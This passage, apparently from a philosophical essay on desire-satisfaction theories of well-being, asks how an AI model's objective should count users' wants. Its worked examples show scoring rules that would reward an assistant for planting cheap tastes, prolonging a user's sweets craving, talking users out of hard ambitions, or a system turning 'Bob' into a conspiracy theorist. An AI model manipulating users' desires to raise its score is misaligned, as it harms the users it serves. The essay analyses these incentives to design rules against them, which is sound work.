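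There is some reason to treat them differently. Mariqueo-Russell argues in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023) that people keep many desires that they aren't currently feeling. Someone who forgets to pay off a credit card still wants to pay it off, and most employees want to keep their jobs even when they aren't thinking about them. An ambition to write a novel similarly persists while the writer is asleep. But between evenings, the user may have no desire for sweets, only a tendency to start wanting them after dinner. A system could apply this distinction only if it could tell a dormant want from a tendency to form new ones.

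Heathwood has suggested treating every desire as a series of very brief ones, each with its own strength, partly to deal with desires that grow or weaken while being satisfied. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this overvalues desires for processes compared with desires for outcomes. Watching a two-hour film satisfies a desire at every moment of the film, while finishing a book satisfies one only for an instant.

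Mariqueo-Russell's alternative makes the benefit of a satisfied desire depend on its average strength and on how long the person has held it. This is partly meant to give less weight to strong but short-lived desires, such as a recovering addict's urge to return to a drug. It works when the urge passes by itself. But if an assistant keeps a craving alive for decades, the craving gets the extra weight intended for lasting aims, at least if it counts as a single desire.

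### Wants that end when achieved

Some wants persist while they are satisfied. A person who wants to stay employed, for example, usually still wants to while employed. Other wants end once they are satisfied, as the desire to finish a novel does when the person finishes it. The assistant can influence how long this second kind of want lasts by influencing how soon the user satisfies it.

To isolate the effect of delay, suppose that the user is certain to write a good novel, wants this with strength 8, and has 40 years left to live. The assistant can help them finish in 10 years, or recommend further courses and revisions so that they finish in 20. Whether the delay increases lifetime preference satisfaction depends on which years count toward the total.

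| Which years count | Finish in 10 years | Finish in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years of wanting, credited with the eventual success | 80 | 160 |
| All years of wanting, with the want frustrated until completion | −80 | −160 |
| Only years in which the person has the thing and still wants it, if the want ends on completion | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if the person continues to want to have written it | 240 | 160 |

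The lifetime sum uses the first reading, which rewards delay. With the original 0.75 chance of success, taking 20 years instead of 10 raises the novel's score from 40 to 80. That 40-point gain is as large as the gain from the assistant's help in the first place. The delay still raises the score as long as the chance of success stays above 0.625. A user may also want to finish soon, which would count against the delay, but that want would have to be fairly strong to outweigh the gain. The same reading would reward an assistant for mentioning dessert at lunchtime so that the user spends the afternoon looking forward to it.

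If the want counts as frustrated until the novel is finished, delay lowers the score, but the novel can never score above zero. The assistant would gain 80 points by persuading the user to give up the novel at the start. If the only years that count are those when the user both wants the novel finished and has finished it, and the want ends on completion, the assistant has no reason to delay the novel or to help with it.

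On the last reading, prompt help produces a larger gain because finishing early leaves more years in which the user has what they want. This gain depends on the want continuing in some form. Choo gives an example involving a desire about the past. Helen loved karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing again and wants to have sung well back then. Choo holds that if she did sing well, she benefits at fifty, while she has the desire. A novelist who still wants to have written a good book could benefit in the same way for decades. The assistant would then have a reason to help early, but also to keep reminding the user of past successes so that this want doesn't fade.

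Counting the benefit only when a want is satisfied doesn't remove the gain from prolonging it. If the benefit is larger the longer the person has held the want, delaying satisfaction still increases it. Parfit finds it plausible that a desire that was someone's strongest for fifty years should count for more than one that was their strongest for five minutes, but he finds it unclear whether duration matters in the same way for weak desires. Neither judgment implies that it is better to get the same thing later.

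### Heathwood's replies

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood defends summative theories. Heathwood thinks that Parfit's addiction case fails to refute them and doubts that the case is even possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, even while knowingly receiving it, yet supposedly gets no pleasure from it. This conflicts with Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it.

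If the injection is pleasant after all, Heathwood sees little wrong with it. Psychology textbooks define addiction partly by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit's drug causes neither. The word "addiction" may therefore bias our judgment. Someone who introduces a friend to good coffee also gives them a strong, easily satisfied daily desire, and we usually consider this a favor.

The remaining difference is that Parfit's addict wants to be cured. Heathwood compares this desire to an aversion to innocent pleasures left by a severe religious upbringing. In his view, it would be best for someone with this aversion to lose it, and second best to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration. The comparison is persuasive if the objection is a leftover from childhood that the person cannot justify. But a user might reasonably object to nightly sweets because they don't want their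 evenings to revolve around food. An assistant that treated every weaker objection as Heathwood treats the religious one would prolong the craving and also try to remove the objection.

Heathwood's 2019 paper offers a different reply, which distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioral sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, a person wants what genuinely attracts them, meaning that they find it appealing, feel some enthusiasm for it and tend to look forward to it with pleasure. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being.

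The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and doesn't enjoy turning them on. Turning on radios does this man no good, and Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably like him. If so, the addict's desire for the drug doesn't count, and the injections don't benefit him. But if the addict finds the drug appealing and likes its effects, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it.

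This reply can also weaken the objection. Heathwood considers a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. The smoker chooses not to smoke, so in the behavioral sense they want most to abstain. But they crave cigarettes with gusto and feel no enthusiasm for going without, so Heathwood counts it as a bad month, justified only by better health later. The same may be true of a user who judges, without any feeling, that they should give up sweets. In the table above, a lasting wish of strength 3 makes prolonging the craving a loss of 38 points. If that wish is only a judgment of this kind, it counts for nothing and the gain returns to 190. The objection of a user who feels disgusted or ashamed would still count, since Heathwood treats such feelings as genuine aversions.

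### Wanting without liking

Research on addiction supports the claim that people can pursue things without enjoying them. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence for a theory they proposed in 1993. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes brain systems that rely on dopamine, a chemical messenger, respond more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This increases what they call "wanting", a pull toward the drug that the person may not be aware of. It does not increase liking, the pleasure of taking the drug.

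Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They never ate voluntarily, but they made the normal facial expressions of liking when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Other evidence comes from Parkinson's patients. Up to 45% of those on drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble or shop. Some patients crave far more of their dopamine medication than doctors prescribe, without liking it more than other patients do.

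In an experiment with cocaine users, one button gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel and another gave salt water. The users said both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Researchers have also made rats return repeatedly to a rod that gave them painful shocks, by stimulating part of the brain whenever the rats encountered it. These results weaken Heathwood's doubt that Parfit's case is possible, at least for behavioral desires. They also support Heathwood's other reply, since it is hard to believe the rats benefited from getting what they pursued.

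The scientific distinction doesn't exactly match the philosophical one, because liking is a response to having something, while genuine attraction can come beforehand. A person might eagerly look forward to a drug and then get nothing from it. Heathwood answers that such a person is usually attracted to the feeling they expect, so if the feeling doesn't come, they haven't got what they wanted. Some recovering addicts find the ritual of injecting appealing in itself, and Heathwood accepts that the ritual then benefits them slightly, though regret and the missing high may well outweigh that benefit.

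Heathwood's restriction would remove the assistant's incentive to prolong joyless compulsions, but not its incentive to prolong cravings that the user also enjoys, which are common. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and the cases in which wanting and liking diverge often involve disease or artificial interference with dopamine. Even in addiction, liking need not decline. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

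The user in the example presumably enjoys sweets, so most of the incentive to prolong the craving remains. Suppose the craving has a strength of 5, of which only 3 reflects genuine attraction. Prolonging it for another 38 years still gains 3 × 38 = 114, more than the puzzle or help with the novel. The puzzle would gain more only if the attraction were weaker than about 2.1. An assistant with several cravings to choose from would prolong the ones the user enjoys most.

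To apply the restriction, the assistant would also need to measure attraction separately from behavior. Heathwood acknowledges that this is difficult, because people's choices can differ from what appeals to them. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, rejects the assumption that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If the assistant infers a desire's strength from how often the user gives in to it, it may overestimate the importance of a compulsion. A system trained on the cocaine users' button presses would have recorded a preference that the users denied having.

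## Setting the tests a better rule must pass

Before replacing the lifetime sum, a designer has to decide which of the assistant's gains are faults. If a satisfied want is good for a person wherever it came from, an assistant that supplies more satisfied wants is doing its job well, and neither the 80 points for the puzzle nor the 190 for the craving needs fixing.

### Making desires satisfied or making satisfied desires

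Some philosophers want whoever exists to do well, but are neutral about adding more people who would also do well. In *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry suggested that someone who values desire satisfaction could take the same view of wants, and be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

Barry mentions a comic film in which a failed songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him in a rock star's body, and somebody else takes over his old life, including his house and his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry agrees. The songwriter wanted his songs to be hits and everything else to stay the same. He may well have more satisfied wants as a rock star than he ever had in his old life, but they aren't the wants he had when he made the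 pact.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, turned Barry's slogan into two positions. On the proactive view, a person benefits from acquiring new satisfied desires, while on the reactive view, a person benefits only from the satisfaction of desires they already have, though the theory must specify what "already" means. The lifetime sum is proactive, and so is Heathwood's standard formula, which ranks lives by their balance of satisfaction over frustration.

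Dietz argues that the two views differ on something basic. The proactive view treats satisfied desires much as a hedonist treats pleasure: more is better, whether or not the person wants more. On this view, a user who has never wished for another pastime still benefits from the puzzle. A company that adopts the proactive view is therefore still deciding what a good life is.

### The case for counting created wants

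Introducing a friend to a hobby or dish that they come to love seems to benefit them, even though they had no unmet desire for it beforehand. Heathwood makes the same point about good coffee. The life of a person who cares about very little also seems to lack something important. Such a person has few frustrated wants, so the reactive view has trouble explaining what is missing, or why it would help them to start caring about something.

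Frustrated wants are a further problem for the reactive view. Giving someone a desire that will go unsatisfied seems harmful, as with the hopeless wish for film stardom that scored −256. If creating a frustrated want counts against the assistant, then creating a satisfied one should presumably count in its favor. A designer who treats the two differently needs a reason. Dietz compares the problem to an old one in population ethics, where many people think it is wrong to create a miserable person but see no duty to create a happy one.

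The last argument concerns death. We usually think death is bad for someone because of the good things it takes away. Many of those things would satisfy wants the person doesn't have yet. Dietz mentions a newborn, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, who may have no significant desires about the distant future. On the reactive view, none of them would lose much by dying. An assistant built on that view would have a weak reason to call an ambulance for the heartbroken lover, because most of the wants the lover would have after being rescued don't exist yet.

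### The case against

Parfit's addict is the best-known case on the other side, but the compulsion and regret make it hard to tell what we are objecting to. Christoph Fehige's example, which Dietz quotes, has neither. Kate swallows a pill that leaves her wanting a certain tree in Sydney to be red, and we, who gave her the pill, have also painted the tree that color. It is hard to see how we have done her a favor. Yet if the wish has strength 2 and lasts 40 years, it adds 80 points to Kate's lifetime sum, as many as the puzzle adds to the user's.

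A defender of created wants might answer that the puzzle is fun and the tree isn't. That reply no longer works if the pill also makes Kate think of the tree with delight every morning, because her wish is then a genuine attraction in Heathwood's sense. Some people will then decide that she has gained something, and Dietz accepts that the force of such examples is open to dispute.

A more abstract objection starts from the idea that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires. Someone who believes a fence is green, and paints it green to make the belief true, has missed the point of having beliefs. Giving yourself desires that you know the world will satisfy looks like the same mistake in reverse, and Dietz says it may strike us as a kind of cheating.

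Connie Rosati's version of the complaint is that what is good for a person must suit that person. Hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination could make someone care about all sorts of things. Their life would then fit them in the sense that they get what they care about, but Rosati says the person "has been made to fit" those things, which may be as alien to them as something they could never care about.

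Rosati objects to starting from the available satisfaction and shaping the person to match it. The assistant in the worked example did this when it chose puzzles because it could always supply them. Offering a few puzzles over breakfast is far gentler than the drastic methods in Rosati's examples, but the same objection applies. Although every taste has causes, many of them outside the person's control, a friend who suggests pottery because you like working with your hands starts from your existing interests.

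Robert Goodin answered Barry in *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991). Goodin thinks we should care about how people's lives go, and that it is a mistake to maximize want satisfaction for its own sake, as though wants had moral claims apart from the people who have them. This explains why Kate's pill seems pointless, but it doesn't settle which created wants to leave out, because the friend with the new hobby has a better life too.

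### Whose verdict counts

Barry was replying to John Rawls, who had objected in 1982 that theories of this kind turn people into "bare persons". A bare person has no fixed commitments and would give up any loyalty or attachment for a life they expected to be more satisfying overall. Barry answered that this follows only if the goal is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Someone who wants their actual desires satisfied has no reason to replace them.

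Arneson, who imagined the taste-changing pill, was less troubled by the bare person. In *Desire Formation and Human Good*, he argues that such trades make us uneasy because we assume the old pursuits are objectively worth more than the new ones. Someone who believes that things are good for us only because we want them should find nothing wrong with the exchange.

St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts one of Arneson's examples in a way that challenges this reply. A happily married philosopher who loves his friends and mountain biking can take a pill that would end these attachments and raise his lifetime well-being. In Arneson's version, the pill replaces them with a desire for such things as mindless work and television. In St. Jules's version, the man will want only to learn about the world, and will spend his days happily reading science.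 Few people think knowledge is worthless, so if the exchange still seems bad for him, a low opinion of the new pursuits can't be the whole explanation.

St. Jules thinks that if the man would rather not take the pill, taking it would be worse for him. The new attitudes should not outweigh the ones he already has merely because the gain is large. Forcing the pill on him would go against his wishes, but if we didn't force it, no one would ever wish we had, because the attitudes that would have approved of the pill would never form.

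One objection is that people often misjudge their own good, for example by ignoring what they will want later. St. Jules agrees that this is a mistake, but the man with the pill isn't making it, because he is ignoring wants that he will have only if he takes the pill. He asks why he should care about those. A ban on manipulation wouldn't be enough either, because it would stop the assistant from changing the man but give it no reason to protect him from an advertiser trying to do the same.

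St. Jules makes two exceptions. The first is that if the person would suffer without the pill, or would later wish they had taken it, then taking it may be better even by the attitudes they would have without it. The second is for people who change their own preferences through practice, since they usually want to change them. The first exception separates Diana's case from Bob's, which real-time reward treats alike. Diana may well wish the morning after being left on her couch that her trainer had nudged her to exercise, but Bob, if left alone, would never wish that he had become a conspiracy theorist.

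Bykvist's view supports the opposite answer. Bykvist judges each life only by how much the person would favor it while leading it, so an academic's distaste for life as a folk fiddler would not count against that life if the academic would love living it. By this standard, the pill benefits the man who takes it, at least if the theory extends to manufactured wants, a question Bykvist leaves open.

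But Bykvist also describes attitudes that seem to matter even if the person is later content. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. Unlike cravings, ideals of this kind aren't conditional on the person still holding them, so it makes little sense to let someone who has lost one decide how much it mattered.

### Moreno's criticism of diagonalism

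In later work, Bykvist applies the same idea to periods within one life and calls it "diagonalism". Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, attacks it using an example from Thomas Nagel. A person lives adventurously when young and quietly when old. The young self scores the adventurous period at 10 and the quiet one at −5. The old self scores them at −3 and 7. There are at least three ways to say how well each period goes:

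| What counts toward a period | Youth | Old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the person feels during it, about either period | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 9 |
| Everything the person ever feels about it | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 9 |
| Only what the person feels about it at the time (diagonalism) | 10 | 7 | 17 |

Diagonalism is named for the position of the two scores it keeps when the four are set out in a square. Moreno objects that the other two may reflect real satisfaction and frustration. Suppose a young person owns a watch they love but already minds that their older self will own a ring. Diagonalism excludes this frustrated desire from the assessment of how well off the young person is.

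Moreno also explains why diagonalism seems right to many people. A person who loves grapes, and knows they will dislike them in old age, doesn't usually want their older self to eat grapes, only to enjoy some now. In cases like this, each self is content to let the other decide, so ignoring what each feels about the other's time loses nothing. Similarly, most people who don't care for puzzles wouldn't mind becoming contented solvers at sixty. But a user who dreads becoming someone whose evenings revolve around food has a real desire about their later years.

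Counting such desires still does not stop the system from influencing Bob. Suppose it shows him conspiracy theories for H days, and each day's Bob scores all H days instead of only his own. Natural Bob exists for one day and contributes −100 × H. Influenced Bob exists for the other H − 1 days and contributes 100 × H × (H − 1). The total is 100 × H × (H − 2), against 10 × H × H for leaving him alone. Both figures are H times what they were under real-time reward, so influencing him still scores higher when H is three or more. Natural Bob's scores now cover the later days too, but he exists for only one day, and the scores of the thousands of later Bobs the system has created outweigh his.

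Bob is safe only if the verdicts the system causes cannot outweigh the ones he would have had anyway, which is the rule St. Jules proposes. St. Jules also considers a compromise that would let new attitudes prevail if the gain passed some threshold, but rejects it because it still imposes too much on the person. A fixed threshold would also be a weak protection, because a gain that recurs for 40 years can eventually exceed it.

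### Ambitions worth giving up

An assistant may still sometimes be right to help someone lose a want. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents do well to encourage an interest in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her partner wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to go together, so one of their preferences has to give way.

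Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, people connected to the machine would be delighted that it is. If satisfaction is all that matters, everyone should be connected, which Zinke finds hard to accept. A natural remedy is to satisfy the preferences people have first, and to change only those that can't be satisfied. Zinke thinks this rule is sensible but doubts that preference satisfaction alone can justify it. The reasons for it seem to come from autonomy, or from being the author of one's own preferences.

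The user's objections can't substitute for such a rule because, as Zinke notes, a thorough manipulator would remove Ann's objection before changing her ambition. A replacement for the lifetime sum therefore has to work even when the assistant can influence what the user objects to.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives a case in which the ambition is within reach. Faith, an Air Force pilot, would become an astronaut if she took one last set of tests. A pill could instead make her content to stay on Earth. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to take the tests. Most ambitions that people bring to an assistant fall between Ann's and Faith's in how achievable they are. An assistant can tell a user the odds honestly without setting out to change what they want. A rule should allow this but give the assistant no extra credit if the user gives up.

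### Wants that exist already

It seems wrong to ignore created wants once they exist, however suspicious of them we are. Dietz imagines a woman hypnotized into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, getting the book benefits her now that she wants it, and her friends have a reason to buy it for her. Dietz calls this Post-Acquisition Benefit.

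A second principle, Bystander Benefit, covers wants that a person doesn't have yet but will have. Suppose a bystander knows the hypnosis will happen and can't prevent it, but can order the book today so that it arrives in time. Ordering it benefits the woman, even though she doesn't want it yet. Dietz thinks both principles should appeal even to someone who accepts the reactive view. By the time of each decision, the want already exists or is certain to arise, so nobody is creating it in order to satisfy it.

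A rule that counted only present wants would fail the bystander and would also fail in more ordinary cases. People benefit from saving money that they will want more later, even if they don't care about that now.

### The six tests

These arguments give a designer six tests for any replacement:

1. The assistant gains nothing by creating a cheap want. The lifetime sum gives it 80 points for the puzzle.
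2. The assistant gains nothing by prolonging a craving past the point at which it would have faded on the no-assistant baseline. The lifetime sum gives it 190 points for the sweets.
3. The assistant gains nothing by removing a hard ambition. Suppose the novel had only a one-in-five chance of success even with help. It would score 8 × 10 × (−0.6) = −48, so the lifetime sum would give the assistant 48 points for talking the user out of it.
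4. The rule leaves room for welcome new interests and for learning. If the user asks for help in finding an instrument to play, and comes to love the cello, the assistant should not lose points for having helped.
5. The rule gives weight to wants that the user will foreseeably have anyway. A user of 25 who never thinks about retirement will still want money at 70.
6. Once a want exists, whatever its origin, meeting it counts. If the user already loves puzzles, a day with one is better than a day without, even if the assistant is to blame for the taste.

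The lifetime sum fails the first three tests and passes the other three. Repairing it is difficult because the two groups are in tension. An assistant that will earn points tomorrow for meeting a want has a reason to create that want today, so a rule that passes test 6 in the obvious way fails test 1. Dietz proposes passing both by leaving a want out of the sum only from the standpoint of whoever is deciding whether to create it. Tests 1 and 4 also involve similar cases, since the cello and the puzzle are both wants the user would not otherwise have had, but the user went looking for the cello. Test 4 requires only that a rule leave room for new interests, so a rule can pass it without rewarding the assistant for them.

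A defender of created wants would reject the first three tests, at least as claims about what is good for the user. On the proactive view, the puzzle and the craving both add something good to the user's life, and dropping a want that will probably go unsatisfied removes something bad. Heathwood would add only that the user must be genuinely attracted to the puzzle and the sweets. The defender would accept tests 5 and 6 but think test 4 does not go far enough, because the cello should earn points like any other source of satisfaction. A strict believer in the reactive view would have the most trouble accepting test 4. On that view, helping with the cello benefits the user only because they already wanted to find an instrument.

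Someone who defends creating new wants could still impose the first three tests on an assistant for reasons other than the user's well-being. Dietz allows that respect for a person's autonomy may favor satisfying the desires they have over giving them new ones, but adds that large enough gains in well-being outweigh such reasons. A designer who relies on autonomy therefore has to make the tests fixed limits on what the assistant may do. If the assistant instead weighed autonomy against well-being, 40 years of satisfied craving could outweigh autonomy.

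## Changing how satisfied wants are added up

The simplest fixes to the lifetime sum keep all of the user's wants and change only the arithmetic. A designer could take an average instead of a sum, ignore how long each want lasts, cap how much each want can contribute, or count only frustrated wants. The table applies each rule to the same life. In the baseline case, the user writes the novel with the assistant's help, and the craving for sweets fades after two years.

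| Rule | Baseline | Taste for puzzles added | Craving kept for 40 years | Novel abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sum | 50 | 130 | 240 | 10 |
| Average, weighted by strength and duration | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Sum without duration | 9 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Sum with at most ten years' credit for each want | 50 | 70 | 90 | 10 |
| Frustration only | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

The rules use different units, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

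### Averages

The average is the lifetime sum divided by a total found by multiplying each want's strength by its duration and adding the results. At baseline this is 50 / (80 + 10) = 0.56. Adding an easy want raises the average, much as an easy course raises a student's grade average. The taste for puzzles raises it to 130 / 170 = 0.76, and the prolonged craving raises it to 240 / 280 = 0.86.

Creating a want raises the lifetime sum if the want is more likely than not to be satisfied. It raises the average only if the new want goes better than the user's existing wants do on average. A want with a 70% chance of success has a satisfaction of only 0.4, so it would raise the sum but lower the average of a user whose existing wants average more than 0.4. But an assistant that can choose which wants to create will choose ones it can always satisfy, so switching to the average makes little difference.

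The bar also applies to wants the user already has, where it does harm. Maximizing the average gives the assistant a reason to talk the user out of a novel with a three-in-four chance of being good, which maximizing the lifetime sum does not. Without the novel, only the sweets remain, and the user always gets those, so the average rises to 1.0. In the example, two years of sweets followed by 38 years of wanting nothing therefore gets the highest possible score.

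New interests that the user welcomes can also lower the average. Suppose the user asks for help choosing an instrument and comes to love the cello, with strength 4 for 30 years and a 70% chance of playing as well as they hope. The cello adds 48 to the lifetime sum but lowers the average to 98 / 210 = 0.47, so an assistant scored on the average loses points for doing what the user asked.

### Ignoring duration

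Without duration, each want's score is its strength times its satisfaction. The novel scores 4 with the assistant's help, and the sweets score 5. Helping with the novel adds 4 points and cultivating the taste for puzzles adds 2, so an assistant with time for only one would now help with the novel. Prolonging the craving adds nothing, as long as it counts as one want rather than a new one each evening.

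The other two incentives remain. A taste for puzzles still adds points, and a novel with only a one-in-five chance of success scores −4.8, so the assistant gains by getting the user to give up the novel. The rule also adds an incentive to keep the user's tastes changing, because it doesn't weight wants by how long they last. A taste for puzzles that lasts 40 years scores 2, while 40 hobbies of the same strength, each lasting a year, score 80. With duration weighting, the two plans would tie.

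Philosophers disagree about whether a desire's duration should count. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* that it should, because counting only strength gives odd results. An enraged driver may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a writer wants to finish a book. If all that matters is how strong a desire is when it is fulfilled, the driver gains more from shouting than the writer does from finishing. And if the writer's enthusiasm dips just before the last page, finishing is worth less than it would have been a few minutes earlier. Counting duration gives more weight to the long-standing ambitions that people tend to identify with.

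The main objection to counting duration is that it seems to favor delaying satisfaction. Mariqueo-Russell replies that delay often brings frustration that cancels the benefit. A child who wants to open presents before Christmas is frustrated every day until then. Someone who wants to climb Everest before they die isn't frustrated in the meantime, and after many years the ambition may have become part of who they are. In that case, Mariqueo-Russell accepts that waiting can make the climb more valuable.

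This is a reasonable view of a climber who has their own reasons for waiting. It is riskier as a rule for an assistant to follow, since many ambitions people bring to an assistant, such as writing a novel someday, have no deadline.

Duration weighting also lets a weak desire outweigh a much stronger one if the weak one lasts long enough. To prevent this, Mariqueo-Russell suggests that each additional period should add less than the one before, and perhaps eventually nothing.

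### Caps and diminishing returns

A simple version of that suggestion gives full credit for the first ten years of a want and none after that. The gain from creating the taste for puzzles falls from 80 to 20, and the gain from prolonging the craving falls from 190 to 40, the same as the gain from helping with the novel. With a five-year limit, helping with the novel gains the most, at 20, compared with 15 for prolonging the craving and 10 for creating the taste for puzzles. Prolonging the craving gains nothing only if the limit is two years or less, which is how long the craving would last on its own, and a limit that short gives a lifelong commitment no more credit than a two-year phase.

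Even with a short limit, the assistant still gains something by creating a want. It also gains by replacing wants that have reached the limit. Under the ten-year limit, four tastes that last ten years each earn a total of 80 points, while one taste that lasts 40 years earns 20.

A designer might instead cap the total for a life. If the cap applies to how the life actually turns out, easy wants act as insurance against the failure of harder ones. Suppose the cap is 50. If the novel succeeds, the novel and the sweets together score 90, which the cap reduces to 50. If the novel fails, they score −70.

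| What the assistant does | Score if the novel succeeds | Score if it fails | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | −70 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Helps with the novel | 50 | −70 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Creates the taste for puzzles | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 10 | 0.75 | 40 |

The taste for puzzles is useless if the novel succeeds but makes up for much of the loss if it fails. An assistant with time for only the novel or the puzzles would still choose the puzzles. If it could create easy wants worth 120 points in total, the user's life would reach the cap even if the novel failed, so the assistant would have no reason to help with the novel.

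Smoother forms of diminishing returns on the total, such as taking its logarithm or square root where the total is positive, change even less. When outcomes are certain, any rule that gives a higher score to a higher total puts the assistant's options in the same order as the lifetime sum does.

Diminishing returns are more appealing in a case that Parfit uses against summative theories. He imagines choosing between fifty years of extremely high quality, full of happiness, achievement and love, and an endless life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the excellent life earns 1,000 points a year and the dull one earns 1, the dull life has the higher total after 50,000 years. Parfit compares this to his Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics, the claim that enough people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number with excellent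 lives. He doesn't believe the endless life would be better, and expects he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

The taste for puzzles outscores help with the novel in the same way, by repeating a small benefit, though it needs only a little over 20 years. To put the fifty excellent years ahead of the endless dull life, later years have to count for less. Capping the total would only produce a tie, because the dull life would eventually reach the cap too. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, the dull life can never earn more than 100 points, while the excellent one earns about 39,500. Over an ordinary lifetime, however, the same reduction makes little difference. It lowers the puzzles' gain from 80 to 66, still well above the 38 for help with the novel.

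### Counting only frustration

A more radical change gives no credit for satisfaction. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. He calls this view antifrustrationism. Peter Singer has compared it to a ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying the preference only cancels that debit.

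If p is the probability that a want is satisfied, its score is

−w × d × (1 − p)

The novel scores −8 × 10 × 0.5 = −40 without help and −20 with it. The sweets score 0 because the user always gets them. The assistant therefore gains 20 points by helping with the novel and nothing by creating the taste for puzzles or prolonging the craving. Kate, who took a pill to make her want a red tree, also gains nothing from doing so. But once a want exists, whatever its origin, meeting it still counts because it avoids a debit. The rule also covers wants the user will foreseeably have later.

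But the incentive to remove ambitions becomes stronger. Talking the user out of the novel at the start raises the score from −40 to 0, twice the gain from helping. If the novel has only a one-in-five chance of success, abandoning it gains 64 points, compared with 48 under the lifetime sum. Any want that might fail scores below zero. The cello, which has a 70% chance of going well, scores −36, so the assistant would get a higher score by ignoring the user's request for an instrument.

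Dietz points out that antifrustrationism is extremely pessimistic about life. It implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for a person than never having been born, and that a single unsatisfied desire makes it worse. Fehige accepts this, but few people designing an assistant would. On this view, each additional year of the user's life would bring new wants that could make the life worse if unmet but could never make it better. Only the user's existing wants could give the assistant a reason to help the user live longer.

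Dietz also doubts that antifrustrationism captures what attracts people to the reactive view, on which helping someone means satisfying the desires they already have. Antifrustrationism treats frustration as an evil to avoid whether or not the person cares about avoiding it, much as a hedonist might treat pain. Deleting a want removes that evil just as well as satisfying it does, so the assistant has no reason to help with the novel rather than end the ambition, unless one is easier or more reliable.

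Moving the zero point again would not solve the problem. Suppose a rule gives each want a score, per unit of strength and time, of b if it is satisfied and a if it is frustrated, then adds up the scores. The assistant gains by creating wants that are sure to be satisfied if b is above zero, and by removing hopeless wants if a is below zero. Preventing both requires b to be at most zero and a to be at least zero. But then a satisfied want never scores higher than a frustrated one, so the assistant has no reason to satisfy anything. To avoid this, an additive rule has to depend on something besides a want's strength, duration and satisfaction.

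### Averaging over past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) has a person's past, present and future selves each score a possible course of life. The person then chooses by a weighted average of those scores. The weights add up to 1, and the probabilities come from what the person believes now.

One of the book's main examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently scores the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. Police training would make her value conformity more, and she would then score the police job at 10. If her past selves get no weight, her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5. She should therefore join the police if her future self has more than two-sevenths of the weight.

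Giving every self equal weight is open to what Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection, named after the Stoic advice to fit your desires to the world. Suppose someone can either work to make their society less oppressive or come to accept it as it is. Their past, present and future selves would all score the improved society at 6. Their past and present selves would score the unimproved society at 2, but a future self who had learned to accept it would score it at k. Acceptance has the higher average if (2 + 2 + k) / 3 is greater than 6, so any k above 14 is enough. An assistant faces the same kind of choice when it can either help with an ambition or make the user content without it.

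Pettigrew finds this result intolerable in cases of oppression. He finds it worrying even when the new values are harmless, because a person who drops their values so easily seems never to have been committed to them. The proposed remedy is often to give the present self more weight, and to give other selves more weight the closer their values are to the present self's. Only values relevant to the decision count toward this closeness.

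This could stop an AI system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Converting him increases the weighted average only if his influenced selves have more than 55% of the weight. If each day of a long life counted equally, they would have nearly all of it. If they get less weight because their values are so far from his present ones, the system may achieve a higher average by leaving him alone.

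The remedy also limits what an assistant can gain by making new wants more intense. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will no longer want this when he retires. If his future self's weight were fixed, a strong enough wish to keep the money would outweigh his present one. If the weight depends on closeness, a more extreme wish also lowers the weight, but this limits the gain only if the weight falls fast enough to offset the wish's growing strength.

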